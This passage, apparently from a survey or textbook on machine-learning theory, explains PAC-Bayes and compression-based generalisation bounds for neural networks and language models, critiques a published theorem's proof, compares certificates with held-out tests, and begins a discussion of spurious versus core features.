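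Ebtekar and colleagues raise an objection that would apply even to a tight bound. Adding the same fixed function $f$ to every model in a family doesn't change the family's Rademacher complexity, because the agreement between $f$ and random signs averages to zero. A ball of weight vectors centred on a bizarre predictor is therefore as complex as a ball of the same radius centred on zero. Likewise, for two-class models, switching every model's answers on one fixed set of inputs doesn't change the VC dimension.

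Complexity measures depend on how varied a family of models is and cannot show which models to prefer. Low complexity can explain why the gap between training and test error is small, but not why such a restricted family fits real labels. The claim that networks generalise because training finds low-norm solutions is therefore at best a partial explanation. The explanation also requires low-norm solutions to suit the data, which is an empirical fact that no generalisation bound proves.

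Ebtekar and colleagues propose to fill this gap with a preference for computer programs that are short relative to the information already available. Their ideal predictor cannot be computed, and they say the evidence that modern AI systems resemble it is preliminary.

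## PAC-Bayes and compression bounds

The ordinary union bound gives every model in a family an equal share of the permitted failure probability $\delta$, but the proof also works with unequal shares. A larger share means a smaller penalty in the model's bound, so before seeing the data, a user can give larger shares to the models that training seems likely to return. This idea led to the first informative bounds for networks with more parameters than training examples.

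### Paying by the bit

Give each model $h$ a weight $P(h)$, fixed before drawing the sample, so that the weights add up to at most 1. By Hoeffding's inequality, the sample flatters $h$ by $\varepsilon_h$ or more with probability at most $e^{-2n\varepsilon_h^2}$. Setting this equal to $P(h)\delta$ and solving for $\varepsilon_h$ gives

$$\varepsilon_h=\sqrt{\frac{\ln\frac{1}{P(h)}+\ln\frac1\delta}{2n}} .$$

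The failure probabilities add up to at most $\delta$, so the bound holds for all models at once.

Description length is one way to choose the weights. Fix a code that describes each model by a string of $\ell(h)$ bits, and set $P(h)=2^{-\ell(h)}$. A series of coin flips spells out the description of $h$ with probability $2^{-\ell(h)}$. If no description is the beginning of another, the flips can start with at most one of them, so the weights add up to at most 1. With probability at least $1-\delta$, for every model that the code can describe,

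$$L(h)\le\hat L_S(h)+\sqrt{\frac{\ell(h)\ln2+\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}} .$$

The bound depends on the length of the description rather than the number of parameters, but the description must be very short. With 60,000 examples and $\delta=0.05$, keeping the penalty to 10 percentage points limits the description to about 1,730 bits, the size of 216 characters of plain text.

Unlike a bound on the whole family, this one has a larger penalty for a lookup table than for a simple rule, because the table must record which inputs were in the sample. *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization* (Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues, 2022) shows with a counting argument that the bound also separates true labels from random ones. There are far fewer short descriptions than possible labellings, so almost no random labelling has a short description. A network that fits the labels confidently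 is itself a description of them, given the inputs. Such a network therefore needs about 166,000 bits to fit 50,000 random labels from ten classes, which makes the penalty 107%.

### Priors, posteriors and divergence

PAC-Bayes bounds extend this idea from single models to distributions over models. The *prior* $P$ is fixed before anyone sees the data used in the bound, and the *posterior* $Q$ can be any distribution chosen afterwards. $Q$ need not come from Bayes' rule. A poor choice of $P$ makes the bound loose but not invalid. A *randomised predictor* draws new weights from $Q$ for each prediction, and its population error $L(Q)$ and training error $\hat L_S(Q)$ are averages over these draws.

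The price of moving from $P$ to $Q$ is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*,

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)=\mathbb E_{h\sim Q}\left[\ln\frac{Q(h)}{P(h)}\right].$$

The KL divergence between $Q$ and $P$ is zero if the two distributions are equal. If $Q$ puts all its weight on one model $h$, the divergence is $\ln(1/P(h))$, the same term as in the weighted union bound.

For error rates $q$ and $p$, let $\mathrm{kl}(q\|p)=q\ln\frac qp+(1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}$. In the version that Pérez-Ortiz, Rivasplata and colleagues (2020) use in *Tighter Risk Certificates for Neural Networks*, the theorem states that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, for all $Q$ at once,

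$$\mathrm{kl}\big(\hat L_S(Q)\,\|\,L(Q)\big)\le\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln(2\sqrt n/\delta)}{n}.$$

The proof starts with a single fixed model $h$, for which the average of $e^{n\,\mathrm{kl}(\hat L_S(h)\|L(h))}$ over samples is at most $2\sqrt n$. Averaging over models drawn from $P$ as well gives the same limit, because $P$ does not depend on the sample. By Markov's inequality, the average over $P$ for the observed sample is then at most $2\sqrt n/\delta$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. Finally, a general inequality shows that, for any $Q$, the average of $n\,\mathrm{kl}(\hat L_S(h)\|L(h))$ over $Q$ is at most $\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)$ plus the logarithm of the exponential's average over $P$.

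Since $\mathrm{kl}(q\|p)\ge2(p-q)^2$, a simpler but looser form follows:

$$L(Q)\le\hat L_S(Q)+\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln(2\sqrt n/\delta)}{2n}} .$$

With a divergence of 5,000 nats, 60,000 examples and $\delta=0.05$, the logarithm is 9.2 and the penalty is $\sqrt{5{,}009/120{,}000}$, or about 0.20. If the randomised predictor makes mistakes on 3% of the training examples, its population error is at most 23.4%. Solving the first inequality numerically lowers this bound to 15.4%. The improvement matters most when the training error is small.

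A posterior spread over many good networks has a smaller KL divergence from the prior than one concentrated on a single network, because it specifies each weight less precisely. Suppose the prior for one weight is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.1, and training moves the weight 0.05 from the prior's mean. A Gaussian posterior centred on the trained weight with a standard deviation of 0.001 adds 4.2 nats to the divergence. If the network still performs well with a standard deviation of 0.05, that weight adds only 0.44 nats.

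### Optimising the posterior

Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, used gradient descent to search for such a posterior. They used 55,000 MNIST images, with digits 0 to 4 as one class and digits 5 to 9 as the other. Their fully connected networks had between 326,000 and 2.4 million parameters.

They first trained each network normally. The prior was a Gaussian centred on the random initial weights, with the same variance for every weight, so the divergence penalised how far the weights moved during training rather than their size. The posterior started as a Gaussian centred on the trained weights, with a separate variance for each weight. At every step, they added random noise to the weights, computed the loss on the training set, and adjusted the centres and variances to reduce the sum of the loss and the PAC-Bayes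 penalty. They used a smooth loss because the gradient of the zero-one loss is zero almost everywhere.

After 200,000 steps, they drew 150,000 networks from the posterior to estimate its zero-one training error, then used the kl inequality to bound the population error. Because they had also tuned the prior's variance, they rounded it to a value from a list fixed in advance and used a union bound to account for the choice.

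The certified errors ranged from 16.1% to 22.3% over six architectures, at 96.5% confidence. The randomised networks misclassified 3.2–3.5% of test images, and the original networks 1.3–1.8%. The certified errors were about five or six times the randomised networks' test errors, but far below the 50% error of guessing. For a network of 471,000 parameters, the divergence was 5,144 nats, or about 0.01 per parameter. The same architecture trained on random labels had a divergence of 201,131 nats and a vacuous bound.

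### The same function at different prices

These bounds measure the distance between distributions over weights, although the error depends only on the function the network computes. In a ReLU network, multiplying a unit's incoming weights by 100 and dividing its outgoing weights by 100 leaves that function unchanged. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds* (Rouchouse, Gonon and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with the one-unit network $f(x)=w_2\max(w_1x,0)$. Suppose both weights are 1, and the prior and posterior both have a standard deviation of 1. The divergence is then 1 nat, but rescaling the posterior in this way raises it to about 10,000 nats.

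They fix this by mapping the weights to a representation that is the same for all rescaled copies of a network. They prove that the PAC-Bayes theorem still holds when the divergence is measured between the mapped distributions. Applying the same map to two distributions cannot increase their divergence, so the new bound is never worse than the old one.

The new divergence is hard to compute, even for Gaussian distributions. Rouchouse and colleagues therefore search for the rescaling of prior and posterior that gives the smallest ordinary divergence, using an algorithm that provably converges to the optimum. They can choose the rescaling after seeing the data and the bound still holds, because the new divergence is no larger than the ordinary divergence under any rescaling.

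In experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, the divergence typically fell by about three quarters and the bound by about half. Some error bounds dropped from above 100% to below it, though on a ten-class task a bound must be below 90% to beat guessing. Part of the looseness of PAC-Bayes bounds therefore comes from how they describe networks and does not reflect how well those networks generalise.

### Compressing the network

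Description-length bounds require a network that works well after compression. In *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale*, Zhou, Veitch and colleagues (2018) used standard engineering tools to compress an MNIST network of 431,000 parameters. They *pruned* it, setting all but 1.5% of its weights to zero, and then *quantised* the remaining weights, rounding each to one of 16 shared values. Storing the positions and values of these weights took 8.1 KiB (a KiB is 8,192 bits). They also added random noise that barely affected the predictions, and a PAC-Bayes argument let them subtract 1.9 KiB from the description length for this tolerance. The resulting bound on the error rate was 46%.

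MobileNet, a small ImageNet network, was compressed to an effective size of 350 KiB. Its randomised version misclassified 35% of the training images. At this size the square-root formula would bound the error at 123%, but a version of the theorem by Olivier Catoni gave a bound of 96.5%. Guessing has an error of 99.9%, so Catoni's bound is only barely informative. The pruned network's error on validation images was 40%.

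Lotfi and colleagues achieved much shorter descriptions by restricting training from the start. Their method has three main steps.

1. *Train in a random subspace.* Let $\theta_0$ be the random initial weights of a network with $D$ parameters, and let $A$ be a fixed random matrix with $D$ rows and $d$ columns. Training adjusts only the $d$ numbers in $w$, and the full weights are $\theta=\theta_0+Aw$. A random seed chosen in advance generates $\theta_0$ and $A$, so neither adds to the description.
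2. *Quantise during training.* Each entry of $w$ is rounded to the nearest of $K$ levels. Gradient descent adjusts both the entries and the levels, treating the rounding step as if it left the entries unchanged.
3. *Encode the result.* Common levels get short codes and rare ones long codes. If the levels need $H$ bits per entry on average, the description takes at most $\lceil dH\rceil+K(16+\lceil\log_2 d\rceil)+2$ bits, including the levels and their frequencies.

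For example, 1,000 entries with seven levels and an average of 2 bits per entry take 2,184 bits, plus about 22 to mark where the description ends. With 60,000 examples, the penalty is 11.3 percentage points, however many parameters the full network has. A larger $d$ lets the network fit the training data better but lengthens its description, so the team searched for the value that best balanced the two. Trying several values of $d$ or other settings adds a few bits to record the choice.

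This method gave a bound of 11.6% on MNIST with a description of about 0.4 KB, and 58.2% on CIFAR-10 with 1.2 KB. Replacing the random subspace with pruning raised the two bounds to 47.9% and 100%. On ImageNet, the bound was 93.5% in the paper's tables and 94.1% in its text, only slightly below the earlier 96.5%, although the description had shrunk to 46 KB.

The reason is that such short descriptions reduce accuracy. The sizes and the bounds imply that the certified network misclassifies about 4% of its training images on MNIST, about a third on CIFAR-10 and nearly three quarters on ImageNet.

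### Learning the prior from data

The prior must not depend on the examples used to compute the bound, but it may depend on other examples. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues trained a network on half of the MNIST training set and centred the prior on the resulting weights. They then trained the posterior on all 60,000 images and computed the certificate from the 30,000 that the prior had not used.

They also used an optimisation target that is tighter than Dziugaite and Roy's when the error is below 25%. With a prior centred on random weights, this target lowered the certified error of a small convolutional network only from 22.8% to 21.7%. The learned prior then lowered it to 1.55%.

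The table compares the main certificates with observed errors. Lotfi and colleagues' rows show the training errors inferred above.

| Work and task | Certified predictor | Certified error | Observed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dziugaite and Roy, two-class MNIST | Randomised network | 16.1–22.3% | 3.2–3.5% (test) |
| Zhou and colleagues, ImageNet | Compressed network with noise | 96.5% | 40% (validation, pruned network) |
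| Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues, MNIST, random prior | Randomised network | 21.7% | 5.1% (test) |
| Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues, MNIST, learned prior | Randomised network | 1.55% | 1.04% (test) |
| Lotfi and colleagues, MNIST | Compressed network | 11.6% | about 4% (training) |
| Lotfi and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | Compressed network | 58.2% | about 32% (training) |
| Lotfi and colleagues, ImageNet | Compressed network | 93.5% | about 73% (training) |

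The 1.55% certificate is close to the test error, but it is much like the result of a held-out test. The network at the centre of the prior already had a test error of 1.04%, the same as the final randomised predictor. The divergence per example was 0.0001, compared with 0.10 for the random prior, so the posterior had hardly moved from the prior. If the prior network also misclassified 1.04% of the 30,000 certification images, counting those mistakes would have bounded its error at about 1.2% with the same confidence, which is tighter than the PAC-Bayes certificate and requires no optimisation of the posterior.

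Lotfi and colleagues point out more generally that, as the divergence approaches zero, the bound becomes a variant of Hoeffding's inequality with the second part of the data as a validation set. On CIFAR-10, they found that applying Hoeffding's inequality directly to the prior network did about as well as published data-dependent bounds, or better. Their own data-dependent bound of 16.6% is therefore a much better certificate than the 58.2%, but it explains less, because its complexity term measures only what the network learns after the prior and places no limit on the complexity of what it learned before.

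Using every labelled example for training could still matter when labels are scarce, but the extra learning produced no measurable gain in the MNIST experiment.

Transfer learning raises the same issue. Starting from a network trained on ImageNet lowered Lotfi and colleagues' bound on CIFAR-10 error from 58.2% to 35.1%. The 35.1% bound is valid for CIFAR-10, but its complexity term does not count what the network learned from ImageNet.

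### What the number says about the original network

Dziugaite and Roy's theorem limits the average error of noisy copies of a network. At most half of the copies can have an error of twice the limit or more. The original network's error could also be that high, because a single setting of the weights has probability zero under a Gaussian posterior and so doesn't affect the average. The original networks made fewer mistakes on the test set than the noisy copies, which is reassuring but does not guarantee that their error is within the limit.

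The gap can be wider for compressed networks. If an original network $f$ is wrong on some input, then either the compressed network $h$ is also wrong or the two disagree. Therefore

$$L(f)\le L(h)+\Pr[f(x)\ne h(x)] .$$

An ordinary CIFAR-10 network that fits its training set perfectly must disagree with the compressed network, which is certified to have at most 58.2% error, on every training image the compressed network gets wrong. Those images make up about a third of the training set. If the two networks disagree as often on new images, the error bound for the ordinary network is about 90%, which is no better than guessing. A useful bound requires a compressed network that closely imitates the original and a way to measure how often the two disagree. Bazinet and colleagues measure this on unlabelled data, as the next section describes.

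### Does compressibility explain generalisation?

Andrew Gordon Wilson, one of Lotfi's co-authors, argued in 2025 that bounds of this kind make deep learning unmysterious. On his view, the number of parameters is the wrong measure of complexity, and a network with millions of them can still generalise if training finds a solution with a short description.

Some experiments by Lotfi and colleagues support this view. On CIFAR-10, a convolutional network compressed better and had a better bound than a fully connected one of the same size. Shuffling the pixels of the images removed this advantage, and shuffling the labels raised all the bounds to 100%. Training on the full data set at every step gave almost the same bounds as stochastic gradient descent (11.2% and 11.6% on MNIST), so the noise of small batches isn't necessary for a guarantee of this strength.

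But the Inception network that Zhang and colleagues trained on CIFAR10 without explicit regularisation had a test error of about 14%, and a bound of 58.2% accounts for less than half of the improvement from guessing to that level. Lotfi and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds favour smaller networks, although larger ones tend to generalise better in practice, which is one of the facts that made deep learning seem mysterious. They also do not claim that a network must be compressible to generalise.

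Suzuki and Wang object that these theories do not explain when a network can be compressed efficiently. Lotfi and colleagues answer that real data are highly structured, and their shuffling experiments are consistent with this. But Ebtekar and colleagues' objection to complexity measures also applies to any fixed code, because the theorem gives no reason to expect short descriptions to fit real labels. Even a short rule that predicts well may rely on a shortcut, such as the background of a photograph.

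Wilson's argument removes the apparent contradiction between a huge parameter count and a guarantee of generalisation. Empirical work is still needed to explain why training on real data finds networks that are both accurate and compressible, and why ordinary networks generalise so much better than their certificates guarantee.

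## Certificates for language models and unmodified networks

The certificates in the previous section covered image classifiers, and most applied to a noisy or compressed copy of a network. Later work extends certificates to language models with billions of parameters and, separately, to unmodified trained networks.

### Obstacles for language models

A language model splits text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every possible next token a probability. Its usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. This loss goes to infinity as the probability goes to zero, but Hoeffding's inequality needs losses in a fixed range. The tokens in a document depend on one another, so they are not an i.i.d. sample. A model with billions of parameters also has a very long description.

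Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, limited the loss by *prediction smoothing*. They mixed the model's probability $p(v)$ for each token $v$ with a uniform guess over the vocabulary of $V$ tokens:

$$\tilde p(v)=(1-\alpha)\,p(v)+\frac{\alpha}{V}.$$

The loss is then at most $\ln(V/\alpha)$. For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and $\alpha=0.1$, this maximum is 13.1 nats. Smoothing adds at most 0.105 nats to the loss on any token. A uniform guess has a loss of 10.8 nats, so a bound is informative only if it is below that.

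Treating whole documents as the independent examples avoids the dependence between tokens but leaves a much smaller sample. Suppose a corpus has 10 million documents and the penalty must not exceed 2 nats. With a loss range of about 13 nats, the description-length bound then allows about 85 kilobytes for the whole model, whereas a billion 16-bit parameters take up 2 gigabytes.

To get descriptions this short, the team devised SubLoRA, which builds on *low-rank adaptation* (LoRA). LoRA keeps each weight matrix fixed and adds the product of two thin trainable matrices to it. SubLoRA generates the entries of the thin matrices from a much shorter vector, so only that vector needs describing. The team also extended the bound to allow measuring the training loss on a random subset of the data, which made the calculation orders of magnitude faster.

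This gave non-vacuous bounds for models with nearly a billion parameters. Larger models compressed better and had better bounds, whereas earlier compression bounds for image classifiers were better for smaller networks.

### Counting tokens instead of documents

The compressed models in that work generated poor text, and the bounds were vacuous for larger models. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and Amos, 2024) addressed both problems by using the number of tokens as the sample size.

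Their proof uses *martingales*, which are running totals whose next step is zero on average, whatever has happened so far. For a fixed model, the running total of each token's loss minus its expected value given the preceding text is a martingale, even though the tokens depend on one another. Azuma's inequality limits such totals in the same way that Hoeffding's inequality limits sums of independent terms. If the 10 million documents have 1,000 tokens each, counting tokens instead of documents increases the permitted description from 85 kilobytes to 85 megabytes.

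The martingale argument directly bounds the loss on contexts that occurred in the training text, with the next token drawn afresh for each. This differs slightly from the population loss, and extending the guarantee to new documents requires a further argument.

Because the description could be longer, Lotfi and colleagues could compress their models less. One method was *Kronecker factorisation*, which builds a large matrix by multiplying every entry of one small matrix by every entry of another. Two 32 by 32 matrices, which hold 2,048 numbers in total, can then describe a 1,024 by 1,024 matrix, which would otherwise take about a million. They also used Monarch matrices, which are built from small blocks and are less restrictive, and *post-training quantisation*, which rounds the weights of a finished model.

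The largest model they covered was LLaMA2-70B, which has about 70 billion parameters. Even at 2 bits per parameter, describing the model takes 17.5 gigabytes, and keeping the penalty to 2 nats with the loss range above would take about two trillion tokens. They call their results the first non-vacuous bounds for models that are used in practice and write good text. The guarantee covers the quantised model's loss in predicting the next token and does not limit how often the model's statements are false.

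### Prompts

A user can also adapt a language model without changing its weights, by searching for the instruction, or *prompt*, that leads to the fewest mistakes on labelled examples. Each prompt $h$ then counts as a candidate model in the bound. The prior $P(h)$ is the probability that a language model gives to $h$, so short and natural prompts have small penalties.

Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025), in *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, report that Victor Akinwande and colleagues used this idea in 2023 to get bounds often within a few percentage points of the test error, but with thousands of labelled examples. They wanted to know whether it also works with 150 to 300. Their task was to classify online comments as hate speech or not, using Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. An automated search edited the prompt for 200 steps to minimise this bound, at 90% confidence:

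$$L(h)\le\hat L_S(h)+\sqrt{2\,\hat L_S(h)\,c}+2c,\qquad c=\frac{\ln\frac{1}{P(h)}+\ln\frac{2\sqrt n}{\delta}}{n}.$$

The best bound came from telling the prior's language model that a prompt for detecting hate speech would follow. The search then found "Is this hate speech?", whose penalty term, $\ln(1/P(h))$, was only 17.4 nats. This prompt misclassified 13.1% of the training examples and 11.2% of the test examples, and the bound was 46.8%. When the search maximised accuracy instead, it found a long prompt with a penalty term of 83.3 nats. Training error fell to 8.7%, but the bound rose to 163% and test error to 14.1%.

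The shorter prompt may not be better on new comments, because the 95% confidence intervals for all the test errors overlap. A bound of 46.8% is only slightly below the 50% error rate expected from a coin flip, and Madras and colleagues concede that it may not be low enough to be useful.

### Answers that a program can check

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards trains a language model on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics questions or coding tasks with tests. When an answer passes, the model receives a reward and becomes more likely to write similar answers. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu, Alur and Kang, 2026) extended compression bounds to this kind of training.

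The model picks its tokens at random, so it may solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next. The probabilities also depend on its weights, which makes it awkward to compare all possible models on one sample. The *Gumbel-max trick* separates the randomness from the model by adding a random number $\xi_v$ to the scaled score of each possible token $v$ and choosing the token with the largest value of $s_v/\tau+\xi_v$. The number $\xi_v$ is drawn from the fixed Gumbel distribution, $s_v$ is the model's score for the token, and the temperature $\tau$ controls how random the choice is. This reproduces the model's probabilities exactly, but the noise has the same distribution for every model.

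Let $m$ be the number of training problems, $k$ the number of sampled answers to each, and $\hat a$ the share of these answers that are correct. If the change to the base model's weights takes $C$ bits to describe, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the accuracy on new problems is at least

$$\hat a-\Big(1+\frac{1}{\sqrt k}\Big)\sqrt{\frac{C\ln2+2\ln C+\ln(2/\delta)}{2m}} .$$

Only the final change to the weights counts towards the bound, regardless of how it was found. Zhu and colleagues therefore trained a "teacher" with ordinary LoRA, then trained a "student" with a far smaller update to imitate the teacher's token probabilities. They rounded each number in the student's update to one of five levels. The students' updates were on average 14,796 times more compressible than the teachers', and the students kept 84–97% of the teachers' accuracy. Training the small update directly by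 reinforcement learning made the bounds 15% worse on average.

The base model was Qwen3.5-4B, which has about 4 billion parameters. The training data consisted of 456,285 mathematics questions, 504,885 programming tasks, 438,908 general-knowledge questions and 2,544,390 requests to be translated into database queries. An update of 7,000 bits, for example, would give a square-root term of 7.3 percentage points for mathematics and 3.1 for database queries. Measuring accuracy on a random sample of 4,096 training problems adds 2.2 points at 95% confidence.

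The certified accuracies were 6–11 points below the students' measured accuracies and 9–51 points above the base model's. The margin over the base model shows that the students learned something that carries over to new problems of the same kind. The guarantee does not cover the teachers, which were more accurate. It also requires the base model to be independent of the training problems. Many of these problems come from public collections, so the base model may have seen some during pretraining. If it did, the theorem does not strictly apply.

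Zhu and colleagues note that models in use are often orders of magnitude larger than theirs, and that nobody has shown that the necessary compression preserves accuracy at that scale. One of their examples, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, has about 397 billion parameters, roughly 100 times as many as their base model and more than five times as many as LLaMA2-70B.

### Certifying a network through a surrogate

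As the previous section showed, the error of an original network, here called the target, is at most its surrogate's error plus the rate at which the two disagree. Bazinet and colleagues use this inequality to certify an unmodified network in two steps. They bound the surrogate's error by any method that works for it, then count the disagreements on $m$ inputs that neither network was trained on. These inputs don't need labels, because the count only compares the two networks' outputs. Inverting the binomial distribution, as for a held-out test, turns the count into an upper limit on the disagreement rate. The target's size, architecture and training method don't appear in the bound.

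Some of their surrogates rely on *sample compression*. If a training procedure can rebuild a model from a small subset of the training examples, the remaining examples act as a test set. The union bound adds a penalty for choosing the subset after seeing the data. Choosing 100 examples out of 43,200, for instance, adds about 9 percentage points to the error bound. The Pick-To-Learn algorithm builds such a subset deliberately. If the subset is chosen at random, there is no penalty, and the result is an ordinary held-out test of the surrogate.

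The targets were a convolutional network for MNIST and a ResNet18 for CIFAR-10. These are the certified errors in per cent, at 99% confidence:

| Surrogate | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Network trained on a random subset | 1.79 | 17.36 |
| Compressed network | 3.45 | 35.06 |
| Pick-To-Learn network | 3.90 | 57.13 |
| Noisy network with a PAC-Bayes bound | 4.83 | 28.13 |
| *Target's test error, for comparison* | 0.50 | 5.84 |

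A norm-based bound for the same targets was above 100 million per cent on both data sets. The best certificates are far more informative, but the strongest of them come from testing the surrogate on labelled images it had not seen. The compressed and noisy surrogates are a similar case, because they started from networks already trained on part of the data. On CIFAR-10, the rest of the compressed surrogate's training added only 0.03 kilobytes and improved it little, if at all.

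The method also counts many of the surrogate's mistakes twice. An input that the surrogate gets wrong and the target gets right raises both the surrogate's error and the disagreement. The compressed CIFAR-10 surrogate had a test error of 14.95% and the target 5.84%, so the two must disagree on at least 9.11% of the test images. Even with unlimited data and no complexity penalty, these error rates would give a certificate of at least 24%.

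Bazinet and colleagues trained the surrogates to imitate DistilBERT and GPT2, two language models that classify Amazon product reviews as positive or negative. The surrogates learned partly from the unlabelled reviews used to measure disagreement, so the union bound had to cover the disagreement step as well, and the surrogate's description length counted twice.

They certified the *Huber loss*, which grows with the square of small errors in the predicted probabilities and in proportion to large ones. With their settings, it cannot exceed 0.18. DistilBERT had a certificate of 0.059 and a test loss of 0.012, while GPT2 had a certificate of 0.152 and a test loss of 0.010. Always giving both classes a probability of one half would result in a loss of 0.08, so the GPT2 certificate is worse than guessing by this measure. They also report certified error rates below 50% for both models.

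The disagreement step can be useful even when neither model has a useful certificate of its own. Bazinet and colleagues compared DistilBERT and GPT2 with versions rounded to 4 bits per weight. In the best set-up for each, the rounding could change the population error by at most about 2 percentage points, which can reassure someone who wants to deploy the smaller version.

### A penalty that ignores the model

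Than and Phan (2025), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification*, report a certificate for unmodified networks that needs no surrogate. They divide the space of possible examples into $K$ regions without looking at the training set, then count the number $n_i$ of training examples in each region. The bound adds the following penalty to the training error:

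$$\sqrt{\ln\frac1{\delta_1}\left(\frac{\gamma}{2n}+\frac{\gamma^2}{2}\sum_{i=1}^K\Big(\frac{n_i}{n}\Big)^2+\gamma^2\sqrt{\frac2n\ln\frac{2K}{\delta}}\right)}+g .$$

Here $\gamma$ is a constant slightly above 1, $\delta_1$ and $\delta$ set the confidence, and $g$ depends only on $K$, $\delta$ and the counts. The theorem assumes i.i.d. examples and a bounded loss, and it allows the model to depend on the sample.

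Than and Phan applied it to 30 ImageNet networks with up to 645 million parameters, using 200 regions and all 1,281,167 training images. With randomly placed regions, the reported limits were between 40.1% and 55.9%, at 95% confidence. Regions based on the validation images reduced the lowest limit to about 30%. These results would be remarkable, since the best compression bound for ImageNet in the previous section was 93.5%.

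However, the penalty does not depend on the model. With the random regions, it is $49.772-13.121=36.651$ percentage points for one version of ResNet50, $47.153-10.502=36.651$ for ResNet101, and the same for the other 28 networks.

The lookup-table predictor shows that the theorem is false as stated. It meets all of the theorem's assumptions and has zero training error, so the theorem would limit its population error to 36.651%. But it is wrong on nearly every new photograph, and if the inputs come from a continuous distribution, exact repeats have probability zero and its population error is 100%. This counterexample comes from checking the published theorem, not from another paper.

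The proof has a mistake where it compares the training error in each region with the model's expected error there. Than and Phan condition on the event that training returned a particular model $v$, then set the average loss of $v$ on the training examples in a region equal to its expected loss on fresh examples from that region, because the training examples are i.i.d. But given that event, the training examples no longer follow their original distribution. If $v$ is a lookup table, it reveals the training examples, and its loss on them is 0, while its expected loss on fresh examples is 1. Applying Hoeffding's inequality to a model chosen for its low training error is the same mistake.

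The argument does work for a model that is independent of the sample, but Hoeffding's inequality already gives a much smaller margin for such a model. The reported limits for the 30 networks are therefore not valid certificates, even though they all exceed the networks' test errors.

Bazinet and colleagues restate an earlier form of the theorem and do not dispute its proof. They object that the theorem cannot distinguish an easy task from a harder one, because in their experiments it gave bounds of 86.55% on MNIST and 90.58% on CIFAR-10. A penalty that does not depend on the model would give similar bounds on both tasks when both training errors are small.

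Than and Phan also found that a weighted sum of a network's errors in the different regions had a correlation of 0.986 with test error across six networks. They measured the regional errors on the validation set, so the sum is itself a measure of error on held-out images, which makes the high correlation much less surprising.

### Compared with a held-out test

ResNet50 has a measured error of 23.87% on ImageNet's 50,000 labelled validation images. If nobody used those images to train or select the network, Hoeffding's inequality bounds its population error at 24.4% with 95% confidence. Than and Phan's bound for the same network was 39.6% when they used the validation images to define the regions. Even if their proof were valid, this bound would be much looser than the one from testing the network directly on those images.

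Bazinet and colleagues measured disagreement on about 10,800 images for MNIST and 9,000 for CIFAR-10. With labels for those images, they could have tested the targets directly. If the targets made mistakes at the same rate as on the test set, the limits on their error rates at 99% confidence would be about 0.7% and 6.4%, compared with 1.79% and 17.36% from the best surrogates. Labels can be expensive, but few are needed to match the surrogate certificates. Three mistakes on 600 labelled MNIST images would give a limit of about 1.7%, and six on 100 labelled CIFAR-10 images would give about 14%.

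Zhu and colleagues could have withheld 4,096 of the 456,285 mathematics problems, or 0.9%. The margin would then have been 1.9 points at 95% confidence, and the certificate could have covered the teacher.

The hate-speech task has fewer examples, and withholding some leaves even fewer for the prompt search. But a person can write a prompt without any examples. The handwritten prompt "Does this input contain hate speech?" had a test error of 14.5%. If it had the same error rate on 250 examples its writer had not seen, the limit on its error would be about 18% at 90% confidence, compared with 46.8% for the optimised prompt.

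If a language model were tested on 10,000 held-out documents using the smoothed loss with a range of 13 nats, the margin on its average loss per document would be about 0.16 nats at 95% confidence. This test does not require compressing the model, but the documents must be new to the model, which is hard to guarantee when developers train on much of the public web. A compression bound avoids this problem by using the training text, but outsiders can compute it only if the developer shares that text.

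## What it means for a model to rely on a real feature

A certificate limits how often a network makes mistakes but doesn't restrict how it reaches its correct answers. A network that tells cows from camels might use the animal's shape or the background, since most cows stand on grass and most camels on sand. Whether it relies on a "real" feature depends on what "real" means, and the word can mean at least five different things.

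### Five meanings of "real"

A feature is any property that a program could compute from the input. It may predict the label in the training distribution. If it does so in every condition of interest, it is a *core feature*. It may be a cause of the label, and people may find it meaningful. It may also belong to the thing recorded, and not be a product of the instrument or the network. These examples show that each property can occur without any given one of the others, with one exception:

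| Feature and task | Predictive in training | Core | Cause of the label | Meaningful to people | Belongs to the thing recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grass, for recognising cows on farms and beaches | yes | no | no | yes | yes |
| Hospital's mark on an X-ray, for diagnosing pneumonia at any hospital | yes | no | no | yes | no |
| Rash that a disease always produces, for diagnosing the disease | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
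| Smoking, for predicting lung cancer from a sample of smokers | no | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Plumage colours that people cannot see, for identifying a bird | yes | yes | no | no | yes |
| Lens flare, for detecting a bright light with one camera | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
| Invisible sensor pattern that makes a program reject photographs, for predicting that program's decisions | yes | yes | yes | no | no |

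However, a core feature always predicts the label in training, because the training distribution counts here as one of the conditions of interest.

The hospital's mark predicts pneumonia if some hospitals treat more cases than others. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann et al., 2024) mentions diagnostic models that depended on hospital identifiers. The rash is an effect of the disease, but doctors can rely on it until a patient uses a cream that clears it. Smoking causes lung cancer, but smoking status does not distinguish one smoker from another. In the last example, the label is the program's decision about the photograph, so a pattern that comes from the camera can cause that label.

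### Learning from images that look mislabelled

Photographs also contain predictive patterns that people do not notice. The evidence comes from *adversarial examples*, inputs altered too slightly for people to notice but enough to make a network misclassify them. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that networks are vulnerable because they use features that predict the label well but that a tiny change to the input can reverse.

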